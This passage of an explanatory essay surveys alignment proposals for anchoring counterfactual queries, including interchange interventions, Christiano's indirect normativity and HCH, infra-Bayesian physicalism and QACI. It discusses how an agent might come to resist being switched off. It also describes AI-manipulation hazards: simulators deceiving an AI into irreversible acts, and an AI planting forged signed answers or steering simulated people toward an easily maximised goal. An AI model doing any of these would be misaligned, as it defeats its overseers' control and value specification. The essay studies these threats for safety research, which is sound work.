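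The same rotation also worked in new situations. When Wu and colleagues found L using one price range and tested it on another, the accuracy was 95%. For the algorithm with two limits, the accuracy was 83% both when they added irrelevant text and when they asked for "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no". These tests are more relevant to counterfactual queries than a similarity score is, because they measure what happens when someone changes the variable. They show that a variable can keep its role when the wording changes, but not that the same rotation would find L after retraining.

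### When any map is allowed

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
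- Some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activity, compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and set the activity to produce that answer. Because the map itself computes the answer, a perfect match is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

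In practice, a map can match an algorithm even to a network that doesn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient, and the algorithm's only internal variable records the order of the names. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

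The designers of the tea assistant could therefore "find" P in a network that has no concept of wanting tea. Restricting the map to linear functions would prevent the worst of this, but could miss a concept that the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on the task, which suggests that these maps had partly learned the task themselves.

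Testing a map on new cases is a useful check. Sutter and colleagues' map had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data. Wu and colleagues had earlier got a similar result when they searched for their algorithm in a network with random weights. Their best accuracy was 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero on new ranges, contexts and wording. The designers could likewise test a map for P on people and drinks left out of its training. But these cases would need to differ enough from the training cases, because Sutter and colleagues' maps often worked on new inputs that resembled the old ones.

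### Tokens or meanings

Finding a variable still leaves open what a counterfactual should hold fixed. A language model writes by choosing tokens (words or parts of words) partly at random. The usual way to work out what it would have written in another situation is to infer the randomness behind its actual choice and reuse it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong in a text game. An agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to confront the animal. Reusing the randomness makes the token "2" more likely, so the agent's caution with the bear counts as evidence that it would have confronted the lion.

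Their alternative adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is brave or cautious. The method infers the randomness behind this variable, predicts the variable's value in the new situation, and then favours actions with that meaning. When the agent meets the lion, it becomes more likely to choose one of the two cautious options.

Pona and colleagues tested this on 250 short biographies written by GPT-2 XL. They altered the model's internal activity so that it would write about women instead of men, and asked what each biography would then have said. With the token method, the person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases. With a meaning variable for profession, it changed in 4%. When a language model chose the categories instead, the main category changed in 12% of cases, compared with 38% for the token method. These results show that the meaning-variable method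 preserves what its designers choose to preserve, but not that profession was the right choice.

The tea assistant faces the same choice. Suppose again that the human chooses tea 75% of the time when someone names it first and 35% when someone names it second. Today someone named tea first, and the human chose it. Would the human have chosen tea if someone had named coffee first? Let a single background variable U, uniform between 0 and 1, determine the human's choice.

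If U determines the position, the human takes the first option when U is below 0.75 with tea first, and below 0.65 with coffee first. Today's choice means U was below 0.75, so with coffee first they would have taken coffee with probability 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87, and tea with probability about 0.13. If U determines the drink, the human takes tea when U is below 0.75 with tea first, and below 0.35 with coffee first, so the probability that they would have taken tea with coffee first is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. Both versions predict the same choices in every experiment, so even a perfectly stable concept of "choosing tea" would not be enough for the assistant to decide which one to use.

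## Anchoring a query to a formally specified computation

Natural latents and sparse autoencoders are both ways of finding P among an agent's learned concepts. Designers could avoid relying on those concepts by defining the query as the output of a program. A program's output depends only on its code and input, just as 7 × 9 is 63 under any theory of physics. The query therefore stays the same if the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics.

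For the tea assistant, the program might be a detailed model of its human that takes a description of an afternoon and returns a request. To ask what the human would have wanted if the assistant had stayed switched off, the designers give the program a description of such an afternoon, without having to find P or set it to 1. The program also settles counterfactuals that no experiment can, because its code includes the equations and background variables they depend on. The hard part is specifying the right program and connecting it to the actual kitchen.

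### Christiano's definition of what a person would want

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for telling an AI how to find out what to value, instead of specifying its values directly. Christiano didn't think his definition solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

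*Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal, and the discussion below it describe a construction with four steps.

1. Record data about a person, such as brain scans.
2. Define H as the simplest model that explains the data. A brute-force search could find H by trying every program in order of length. Nobody has to carry out this search, because describing it is enough to fix which program H is.
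3. Define T as a computer with unlimited time and memory, and let H use it. The mathematical definition of a Turing machine would do for T, and so would a formal specification of the programming language Python without memory limits.
4. Let H and T run until they produce a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

Christiano expects the simulated person to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and some colleagues, perhaps by copying themselves or by simulating worlds like Earth. They can then take as long as they like to work out what the AI should do.

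The output is a single number, U, rather than the utility function some readers expected. A utility function gives a value to each possible state of the world, so it needs some way of describing those states, which would bring back the choice of ontology. A single number can still guide the AI, because the simulated people can simulate the AI as well and make U depend on what it does. The real AI runs the same program as the simulated one, so it can expect a higher U if it acts as those people would like.

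This link also gives the AI some influence over what it is trying to maximise. One commenter worried that the AI could lead the simulated people to settle on a U that is easy to maximise. Another replied that the initial program should take no input from the AI, and that its people should not simulate the AI until they can do so safely. This would protect the early stages, but the design later relies on the AI's choices affecting U, so its safety then depends on the simulated people's judgement.

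Other commenters doubted that the person would cope. Someone alone with an all-powerful computer might grow resentful, or keep putting off the task in favour of more enjoyable simulations. They might also care more about hypothetical people once they realised that they were one, as Christiano acknowledged. If their values were partly selfish, they might direct the AI to look after them rather than the real people outside. They could also accidentally start an endless loop, in which case U would never appear. A time limit of a million years would catch most such mistakes, but Christiano wants the person to be able to run programs of any length eventually, which rules out a fixed limit.

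### A person who can consult copies

Christiano later proposed a shorter specification called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether the assistant should offer tea to a person whose doctor has advised against it. Hugh might ask the machine why doctors give this advice, how much harm one cup does, and whether people usually want to be reminded. If Hugh and his copies each ask three questions, down to four levels below him, then 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 Hughs contribute to the answer, and none of them has to spend centuries alone with a computer.

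In 2016, Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though it had plenty of problems. One problem is that the definition doesn't ensure that the chain of questions ends. If Hugh always passed the question on unchanged and repeated the machine's reply, every answer would satisfy the definition. The designers could prevent this by limiting the number of levels.

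Nobody can build a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly, but a prediction algorithm could take its place. The system's answer is then the algorithm's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting the same imperfect system. The system can't be more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano suspects it would be less capable. A more cautious Hugh is more likely to give answers that reflect Hugh's interests, but makes the system less capable. For a counterfactual query, the computation now includes whatever the algorithm has learned about Hugh, so retraining the algorithm changes the answers. Freezing it has the same drawback as freezing the assistant's old model.

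### The simplest program that fits the data

Christiano's 2012 definition has to pick out the right person using only the recorded data and a preference for simplicity. If the definition includes the data itself, the agent doesn't have to locate a file in the physical world. But many programs can reproduce the same data. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four kinds of program that predict what a person will type next:

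- one that simulates the person and their immediate surroundings
- one that simulates the whole Earth
- one that simulates the universe from the beginning and looks up the person
- one that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours

The usual measure of simplicity is program length, regardless of running time. A program that repeats a step 10^100 times can be shorter than one that repeats it 73,918,264,507 times, because the larger number takes fewer symbols to write. Simulating a universe can therefore count as simpler than simulating one brain. Suppose a full description of the brain takes 10^15 bits, the laws and starting state of the universe take 10,000 bits, and directions for locating the person take another 1,000. The program that simulates the universe is then much shorter, provided the universe is deterministic, so that no further bits are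 needed to record chance events.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described this problem. A description of the whole universe reproduces the person's behaviour without isolating anything about the person. This matters because the next step gives H a computer that the real person never had. A model of a brain has an obvious place for new inputs, but in a program for the whole universe, somebody has to decide where to insert them and how much of the surrounding physics to alter. The recorded data can't show which choice is right, because they include only inputs that really occurred. Holtman's table of past observations had a similar defect, since it fitted the past perfectly but was useless for planning.

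A simulator with its own aims would be worse. A civilisation with vast resources could simulate the experiment, return the correct data for every recorded case, and return whatever suits its purposes once H is in the hypothetical setting. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose it. If the designers averaged over all the programs that fit the data, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, a simulator's program 20 bits shorter than the intended one would have about a million times its weight. It is disputed whether such simulators would have the shorter programs. The tea assistant could face the same problem on a smaller scale if a program reproduced a thousand recorded afternoons and then returned "coffee" whenever the input described an afternoon with the assistant switched off.

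Changing the measure of simplicity may remove some of these hazards, but probably not all. For example, a penalty on running time would count against simulating a universe to predict one person, but it would also count against an accurate model of the person's brain and might favour a crude one.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano says that this way of modelling a person was never really necessary and has mostly been superseded by later ideas. Christiano considers it more important to define values by what the person would do in a favourable environment. Christiano also responds to the objection that minds are too fragile to specify, arguing that fragility makes the task easier because a slightly wrong model of a mind soon makes predictions that observations contradict. This is a good answer to accidental errors, but it doesn't help against a program that matches the person everywhere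 except in the hypothetical setting.

### Whether an AI could use the definition

Even if the definition picks out the right person, the AI has to work out something about U without being able to run the computation. Christiano argues that it can. People can't run the computation either, yet they can tell that torturing humans would probably be bad according to U, and an AI that reasons as well as people do should reach the same conclusion.

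A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* raised a doubt by imagining that the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would then begin with a brute-force search for data that match the hash. If the hash were long enough to match only one set of scans, the definition would pick out exactly the same H and U. But an AI that had only the definition couldn't recover the scans, so it couldn't tell that torture would be bad according to U, as people can because they know where the hash came from.

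Christiano replied that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another, and either use their methods or ask them. The commenter doubted that it would know what to ask, since nobody has a formal definition of "torture" to give it. Similarly, the tea assistant might have a query that keeps its meaning through every change of physics and still not know whether to make tea.

Christiano later raised a basic concern about the 2012 definition, that an AI able to gain power might be unable to reason about anything so abstract. A lesser concern was that people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), therefore defines utility through questions about possible futures. A person today delegates the decision to a person in a possible future where the AI protects people. That person can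 delegate to someone even later, and so on. Each says what they want their own future to be like, and ideally none of them can tell that their world is only a possibility. Christiano expects an AI capable of seeking power to be able to answer such questions because it must already be good at predicting people and the future.

However, the chain may pass through futures that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can gain power without being able to predict those futures well. Christiano hopes to limit this problem by delegating only to people very similar to those who will actually exist. People in a possible future may also say they are satisfied when they aren't, because complaining may lead the AI to bring about a different future in which they never exist. Christiano does not know how to handle this.

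ARC's version is easier for an AI to use, but it gives up the advantage of a fixed program. The future people and their answers are part of the AI's learned model, so the designers would have to find them again whenever the model changed.

### Asking which programs the universe runs

A more ambitious approach keeps the programs and gives the agent a general way to connect them to physics. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) develops a theory in which an agent can ask which programs the universe runs, whatever theory of physics the agent currently believes.

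Infra-Bayesianism, the first half of the name, is a theory of decisions under uncertainty. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains that it is for situations where you can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent picks the action with the lowest expected loss under a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the set.

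Kosoy and Appel considered giving each theory of physics a map to the ontology in which the agent's values are written, much as de Blanc's φ links two models. They objected that such maps make strange hypotheses cheap. Once a hypothesis includes a way of identifying paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red. They therefore define values over programs rather than physical things:

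1. List the relevant programs and every combination of outputs they might have. One combination may include 7 × 9 = 63 and another 7 × 9 = 16, since the agent may not know which is right.
2. For each theory of physics, state how these combinations go together with physical states.
3. For each physical state, find out which outputs could have been different without changing it. If only one output of a program is compatible with the state, the universe runs that program. Kosoy and Appel call this step the bridge transform.
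4. Discard the physical states. Keep the programs' outputs and the information about which programs the universe runs, and make the agent's loss depend only on these.

Theories can describe physical states differently, but the last step produces the same kind of result for all of them. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) illustrates the third step with multiplication. The universe computes 7 × 9 if anyone enters it into a working calculator, works it out mentally or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, because each of these makes a physical fact depend on the answer.

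A program's output can also make only a partial difference. Suppose a program returns 1 if the human wants tea and 0 if not, and the only physical fact is whether the human accepts a cup. As in the original tea model, the probability of acceptance is 0.8 if the program returns 1 and 0.2 if it returns 0. Acceptance and refusal each have a probability of at least 0.2 whatever the program returns, so a total probability of 0.4 doesn't depend on the output. If the agent has no idea what the program returns, the bridge transform gives a probability of at most 0.4 that the universe is not running it.

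Kosoy and Appel also prove a result about changes of ontology. Suppose an agent moves from a theory of everyday objects to a theory of atoms that agrees with it. The agent may discover that the universe runs more programs than it had realised, but it will not have to withdraw any it had already identified. If the extra detail depends on the programs only through the everyday objects, the agent's conclusions about the programs stay the same. The result requires the new theory to be a more detailed version of the old one, so it wouldn't cover de Blanc's agent, whose corridor turned out to have a fifth square.

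### What this would do for a counterfactual query

If the human's brain corresponds to a program, a question about what the human would have asked for is a question about that program's output for a given input. That question has the same form under every theory of physics. The agent can also reason about the answer without fully simulating the human, just as someone can predict they would dislike a thunderstorm without imagining every raindrop.

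The theory treats the agent's own actions in a similar way. To consider a different policy, the agent restricts its beliefs to the combinations in which its own program returns the actions the policy prescribes. "If the assistant had stayed switched off" could then become "if the assistant's program had returned 'do nothing'". Kosoy and Appel apply the restriction only to situations the agent has really experienced with its computer working correctly, so that it isn't held responsible for copies with false memories. They describe this definition as tentative.

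Designers who don't have the human's program could write a simpler theory of people. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with an agent that wants diamonds. Its designers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has an exact meaning, such as classical physics or an early form of quantum mechanics, and write a program that simulates it. When the agent adopts a better theory, it checks whether the universe runs the simulation for a history that contains diamonds. No choice of theory is uniquely correct, so the designers decide what counts as diamond when they write the program. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human preferences could work similarly, with a theory of people in place of the theory of physics.

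For the tea assistant, the program would be the old model with P in it. Setting P to 1 in that program would always give 0.8, just as in a frozen copy of the model. Unlike with a frozen copy, the assistant could check whether the program still describes anything real. When it learned that its human has no preference before the offer, it could conclude that the universe doesn't run this program, instead of translating P into the nearest available thing. But the tea model involves chance, and Kosoy and Appel leave open how to handle theories that do. Under their original theory, an agent can also never be sure that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the physics could still reveal it.

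The agent's model still matters in the second step, where a hypothesis specifies how programs and physical states are related. Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs the universe runs. If a hypothesis includes the claim that a program returns a certain output, the bridge transform treats that output as part of the physical record, even though it may be only the agent's opinion. They suggest that different agents might be able to agree on such facts, but they have not proved it.

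### Difficulties and recent changes

Because the original theory can't rule out that a program is running, it restricts what an agent can want. The agent's loss can never increase when the universe runs more programs, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must welcome extra copies of itself and treat its death as the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. An agent with a user's values would prefer any future, however terrible, to the destruction of everything the user cares about. Kosoy and Appel expect this to matter little in practice, since an AI with only those two options would already have failed badly. But in a later review, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

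The 2025 revision in *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the requirement. Under its new bridge transform, the universe is assumed not to run a program unless something in the hypothesis means that it must. An agent can then believe that a program isn't running, and can consider some futures worse than nothing. But the revision gives up the useful property that narrowing a belief never reverses a confident conclusion. For example, an agent that knows nothing about a program's output or its connection to physics will confidently conclude that there is no connection. If it then becomes certain of the output, it will conclude that the universe does run the program. Kosoy also thinks that, even under the new definition, an agent can learn from experience that a program is running but can't become confident that one is not. The assistant could therefore believe that P had lost its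 counterpart, but might never be able to establish it.

Simulators also remain a danger. An ordinary agent's hypothesis must specify where in the universe the agent's camera and controls are, which makes the hypothesis longer. A distant civilisation could run a simulation in which these locations are much easier to specify, convince the agent that it lives there, and then change the simulation to get it to act irreversibly. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the agent identifies itself by its own program, so the true hypothesis no longer has to specify these locations. They expect this to make such attacks weaker and easier to defend against, but not to prevent them.

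*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) extends the theory to quantum physics, which the original could not describe, though it calls the framework somewhat tentative. The largest gap in 2025 was the lack of a theory of learning. Researchers had no bound on regret, which is how much worse an agent does than it would have with the best available policy. Without such a bound, nothing guarantees that an agent will learn which programs the universe runs before it has to answer a query. Kosoy has drafted a definition of successful learning for these agents, in which the agent experiments with programs on a trusted computer before acting in the world.

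Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism. A proposal for aligning AI, now called computational superimitation, builds on it. The AI would infer a user's values by measuring how intelligently the user's program pursues each possible goal. Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligent AI this way, but only after researchers have developed the theory much further and thoroughly checked its assumptions.

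## Anchoring a query to stored data

Kosoy and Appel's agent has to work out which programs the universe runs. A stored file is a simpler target because a match between two strings of bits can be checked exactly. A proposal called QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval" (*the QACI alignment plan*), builds a counterfactual query on such a file. Leake and Persson give the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They developed it at Orthogonal, a European non-profit that announced its launch in April 2023, according to LessWrong's *Organization Updates*.

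Leake explains the plan in a companion piece written as a dialogue. Before launching an AI, people generate a large file of random bits, and a person reads it immediately. If the file is noise, as it will be in reality, the person has nothing to answer. If it contained a readable question, the person would spend about a week on it and then save the answer in a second file. The AI's goal depends on what that answer would have been if the first file had held different bits, such as the text "please return a good scoring function over actions". The week comes before the AI's launch, so the AI can't pressure the person into a more convenient answer.

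The tea assistant's designers could do the same. They would have the human read a random file and, a week later, ask what the human would have replied if the file had said, "Which drink should the assistant serve?" Nobody would need to find P, but the designers would need a way to identify the file under any theory of physics and to define what changing its bits means.

### Locating a file in a universe

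Leake and Persson's formulas don't use words like "computer" and "file", because those words belong to a particular ontology. Leake and Persson consider every universe that a computation could produce. Each universe has a starting point α, which includes its laws, and passes through world-states ω, each a complete description of one moment. P(ω′ | ω) is how much of ω's future consists of ω′.

To locate a file b of n bits, they search for pairs of programs. A reader, f, splits a world-state into an n-bit string and a description τ of everything else. A writer, g, combines a string with τ to produce a world-state. The pair has to meet two conditions:

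f(ω) = (b, τ)

f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every n-bit string b′

The first means that the reader finds the real file. The second means that if the writer inserts any other string, the reader finds that string and the same τ. Together, g and τ define a location γ, which maps new bits b′ to the altered world γ(b′) = g(b′, τ).

Many pairs of programs meet these conditions, so each location gets a weight:

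weight of γ = Σ K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × average of [ S(ω, γ(b′)) / (running time of g + running time of f) ]

The sum is over all the programs and world-states that give γ, and the average is over all strings b′. K is higher for simpler programs. It takes account of ξ, a piece of information that several searches can share, such as how to read a particular laptop's memory from the underlying physics. The term δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state in the part of history being searched. S measures how much past the real and altered worlds have in common:

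S(ω, ω′) = Σ P(p | α) × P(ω | p) × P(ω′ | p), summed over all world-states p

S is large when the same earlier states could easily have led to either world.

### An example with two bits

For example, a universe might have six on/off cells, currently 1 0 1 1 0 0. The first two cells are the question file, the third is 1 if the human is at home, and the other three describe the kitchen. The obvious reader returns the file, 10, and the remaining cells, τ = 1100. To ask the question 01, the writer puts 01 in front of τ and gets 0 1 1 1 0 0. The third cell is still 1, so the human is still at home to read the question.

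Another pair of programs also meets both conditions. If the file starts with 1, its reader flips the third cell before storing it in τ, and if the new file starts with 1, its writer flips that cell back. In the real world, τ = 0100. When this writer inserts 01, it flips nothing because the new file starts with 0, so it produces 0 1 0 1 0 0, and the human is out. The reader finds the right bits in both worlds, but the query has become "What would the human have answered if the file had said 01 and the human had been out?"

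The weights are meant to favour the first pair. Suppose two coin tosses produced the file, and the human is at home on 90% of afternoons. For simplicity, assume that a single earlier state leads to all these worlds. Each world with the human at home then has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and each world with the human out has probability 0.025.

For the first pair, S is 0.225 × 0.225, or about 0.051, for all four possible files. For the second pair, S is also about 0.051 for the two files that start with 1, but only 0.0056 for the two that start with 0, so the average is about 0.028. Suppose the first pair runs in 10 steps and the second in 12, and the second is two bits longer. In the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit divides the weight by four. The first location then has about 35 times the weight of the second (16 × 1.2 × 1.8).

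The coin tosses matter because, if earlier events had made 10 inevitable, no earlier state could have led to both the real world and an altered one at that moment, and S would be zero for every replacement other than 10. Leake remarks that if the question is quantum-random, inserting another string may only mean finding another branch of the same history, where the random process gave that string instead. Leake and Persson accordingly sketch the universe as a quantum computation, where a world-state that occurs in no branch has no future to search for an answer. A branch where random bits spell out a question is extremely rare, but no rarer than the branch with the actual file, since every string of the same length is equally likely.

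### Why the file has to be long and random

The string 10 also appears in the fourth and fifth cells, which are unrelated to the question. A reader can even create a match where there is none. The last two cells hold 00, but a reader that stores the key 10 can flip the fifth cell and report 10. If the writer uses the same key, the writer and reader together meet both conditions, and the key adds only about two bits to the programs.

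If the file is one gigabyte of random bits, a key that produces it from blank memory would take about eight billion bits, and almost certainly no shorter program could produce it. A key that reads the bits from where they are actually stored is far simpler, so a long random file works as a kind of address. Leake chose bit strings for this reason, after considering PreDCA, Kosoy's earlier proposal, which identifies the AI's user by looking for a program with certain properties.

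Orthogonal argues against goals that point to concepts in an AI's model, because those concepts can break as the AI learns. In the discussion of that argument, a member of the project says that even "diamond" is harder to define robustly than a piece of data causally connected to a human. The tea assistant's designers had to decide how much error to tolerate when choosing between possible meanings of P, but checking whether two files are identical requires no such decision. A file also can't split into a craving and a judgement, as a concept can, when the assistant learns more psychology.

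A commenter objected that every part of an ontology can drift, including the foundations of mathematics. This is weak against comparing strings, since no dispute about foundations is likely to change whether 10 equals 10. It is stronger against the claim that some arrangement of matter stores a string. The reader program has to encode that claim, and only the program's weight favours one encoding over another.

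### Finding the answer

Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the query has to consider every possible answer and measure how easy each is to find in the altered world's future. A short answer such as "tea" would turn up everywhere, by chance or with the help of a small key. The person therefore adds a signature before saving the answer:

Sign(π, q′) = H(π followed by q′), followed by π

Here π is the answer, q′ is the substituted question, and H is a hash function whose output looks random and has a fixed length. Leake and Persson provisionally set that length at 2³¹ bits, or about 270 megabytes. If γ_q is the location of the question file, the weight of an answer is

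QACI(q′)(π) = total weight of all locations of Sign(π, q′) in the future of γ_q(q′)

The signing is meant to make a short answer as hard to find by accident as the question file. This works only if H is slow to compute. Leake and Persson require it to take longer than the correct reader and writer could run, since otherwise a reader could compute the signature itself and "find" a signed answer in blank memory. People must also be able to compute H, while the AI must be unable to do so by any trick. For example, H might need a quantum computer when the AI has only ordinary ones.

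But the simplicity measure they suggest weakens this protection. It only mildly penalizes the time needed to print a program. N steps reduce the weight about as much as log₂ N extra bits of length. A short program could spend 2^100 steps computing the signature and then print a reader that contains it as a key. That reader would run quickly, and the long calculation would reduce its weight only as much as 100 extra bits would, rather than the two billion bits in the signature. The question file doesn't have this weakness, because it can't be computed from anything shorter. Leake lists the hash among the parts that need more work, and suggests requiring the programs to be agents that are trying to locate the file in the intended way. That requirement would bring back a concept that needs interpreting.

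### From an answer to an action

The person's answer should be a mathematical expression for a scoring function, u, which gives each action available to the AI a number from 0 to 1. The expression can contain QACI queries, so the person can leave the problem to another run of the same week and pass on notes about any progress, much as Hugh consults copies of himself in HCH. In case a truck hits the person during one of these weeks, Leake suggests arranging many runs in a network so that the person in a later run can notice a missing reply and carry on. All the runs use the same location for the question file, because choosing a new one each time would let errors build up.

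The score of an action a is then an average over universes, locations and answers:

Score(a) = Σ w × u(a)

where w is the weight of each combination. The AI chooses the action that it estimates will score highest, outputs it and stops. Leake expects a powerful AI to use its one action to build a better AI.

Before averaging, Leake and Persson rescale the answers found from each question location so that their weights add up to 1. They do this so that the person is free to do complicated things during the week, and so that a location doesn't count for less because its answer is hard to find. But rescaling also raises the weight of bad locations. In the six-cell example, the second location sends the human out, so nobody answers the question 01. The search still finds something, because K gives every program a weight above zero, including readers with the whole answer stored in a key. Rescaling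 then gives these spurious answers the same total weight that a real answer would have had.

Suppose the correct location gives tea 0.9 and coffee 0.2, and the spurious ones average 0.1 for tea and 1 for coffee. If the correct location has 35 times the weight of the spurious ones combined, tea scores about 0.88 and coffee about 0.22, so the assistant still serves tea. Leake calls such errors naive mislocations and hopes that the correct locations will outweigh them in the same way.

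### What changes along with the file

In a real computer, the file soon exists in several places, such as the disk, memory, the screen and a backup. A reader could locate the backup, and the corresponding writer could change it without changing what the person sees. Exact matching can't rule this out, because the copies are identical. The shared-past term can help, since hardly any history leads to a file and a backup that disagree in billions of places. But once anything has copied the original, the same term also counts against changing only the original. To share much of its past with the real world, the altered world needs new bits on the disk, the screen and everywhere else the original bits have affected. The simplest time to replace the bits is therefore the instant the random process produces them, before they leave other traces.

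The formulas leave all this to the weights, so the query always has a definite answer, unlike do(P=1) after a split. In a discussion of an earlier version, Leake said that the counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but would not be under-defined. The agent therefore can't choose a convenient reading after its model changes. But if the weights favour the wrong reading, the agent will act on it without any sign that the query has failed.

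*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the proposal, already lists garbled results as a danger. A program that works in the real world might return so much garbage when run on an altered one that the useful answers are lost. The sketch also lists the danger that arbitrary details of how programs are written could determine most of the result. One partial remedy is to have the person compare pairs of actions, present each pair in both orders, and count a preference only if the two replies agree. If someone's choice between tea and coffee depends on which comes first, for example, that choice would not count.

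### Forged answers

Leake is more worried about adversarial mislocations, where an agent gets the search to find files that the agent planted. An AI created after the question could fill its surroundings with signed answers that serve its goals. Hostile civilisations elsewhere might do the same, like the simulators that threaten definitions based on the simplest program.

One defence is to prefer the answer closest in time. For each reader and writer, the search keeps only the world-states with the highest δ, which falls with the square of the number of steps after the question. If the same reader would find both the person's answer and a later forgery, only the person's answer counts. (The printed formula makes this comparison separately for each τ, which leaves almost nothing to compare, because two moments rarely agree on everything outside the file. Leake and Persson's description in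 words applies it to all the world-states where the programs work.)

The defence is weaker against a forgery that needs a different reader. A forgery a million times further from the question has a δ lower by a factor of about a trillion, but a reader 20 bits shorter offsets this, since 4^20 is also about a trillion. A capable adversary would try to store its forgeries where a very short program could find them.

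Causal order provides a second defence. People create one large file of observations before the question and another between the question and the AI's launch. These files might include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and the AI's own code. The query searches for the question in the first file's future. It also requires the second file to be more in the question's future than the question is in the second file's, which Leake describes as a bit hacky.

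"Before the AI" therefore means "before a file that people made before launching the AI", so the formulas don't need a way to identify an AI. They apply this test only to the question. Leake's dialogue first proposes that the answer must also come before the AI, but the final formulas omit this condition. They search the whole future of the altered world and rely on closeness in time to find the person's answer first. Somebody in that world might launch a dangerous AI during the week itself, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem.

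"Future" is also defined loosely. In Leake and Persson's sketch of physics, the measure of how far one world-state lies in another's future depends on how much of each state occurs and at which step, counting from the start of the universe. The later state need not have developed from the earlier one, so a later state in an unrelated branch can count. Leake expresses little confidence in this part. The dialogue includes a request for someone who knows more physics to consider whether a universe with many branches would let hostile agents forge any file.

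Signatures are the third defence, but they don't identify who signed. H takes only the question and the answer as inputs, and neither is secret, so anyone able to compute H can sign a forgery, including a later AI with the right kind of computer. Leake's dialogue had suggested including some information closely tied to the actual world, which would at least make forgery harder for agents elsewhere.

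Leake and Persson also consider reducing the harm from forgeries that get through by combining the scoring functions using a bargaining rule called Rose instead of averaging them. Rose is meant to make threats less effective.

### Outside criticism and later work

The most common objection is that no AI could calculate all this. A post called *to MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* raises it in its title, and a reply explains that QACI only refers to locations in a theoretical computation of the universe. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) defends QACI much as Christiano defended his own definition, arguing that the AI only needs to recognise that the formula points to human values. QACI is somewhat less vulnerable than Christiano's definition to the objection that an AI couldn't tell what such a formula was about, because the observation files include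 readable text and an explanation of the plan.

Commenters on *The formal goal is a pointer* also asked whose values the pointer leads to and what the AI does while its guesses are still poor. On the first problem, the post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on similar values if they were rational enough, while a critic preferred pointing to a social process that most people could trust. The second problem is more serious for QACI than for the tea assistant, whose wrong guesses only lead to the wrong drink, because QACI's single action is supposed to launch something much more powerful.

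A commenter on Leake's dialogue raised the related concern that the AI would probably have to be superintelligent before it worked at all, because it must be confined so that its output is its only effect on the world and must reason about an extremely abstract formula. The commenter wanted a design whose capabilities people could increase gradually. Someone made a similar request in the discussion of Orthogonal's case for formal goals, and a member of the project replied that scoring actions, rather than whole worlds, should let a weaker system give weaker outputs, such as readable advice. This limits the effects of a bad guess, but a weaker system will also make worse guesses about the score.

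At its launch, Orthogonal called QACI its main agenda and expected significant progress within months to years. Several definitions in the published formulas were still marked as tentative. In a follow-up, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake calls hostile hypotheses in the prior a strong crux for designing an AI's goal. A prior is the weights a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing evidence, and in QACI they come mostly from program length.

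The follow-up sketches a prior that isn't based on programs. It would assign probabilities to what the user believes, and the user would supply evidence by making explicit claims, including some about their own likely behaviour. The AI would use these claims to predict what the user would say after long reflection. The prior wouldn't need an exact model of the user if it contained a hypothesis that passed control back to the real user. Leake describes most of the mathematics as pseudomath, and worries that adding rules of inference would bring back a prior over programs in another form. One commenter asked whether the whole prior would collapse if the user judged some important part of logic poorly.

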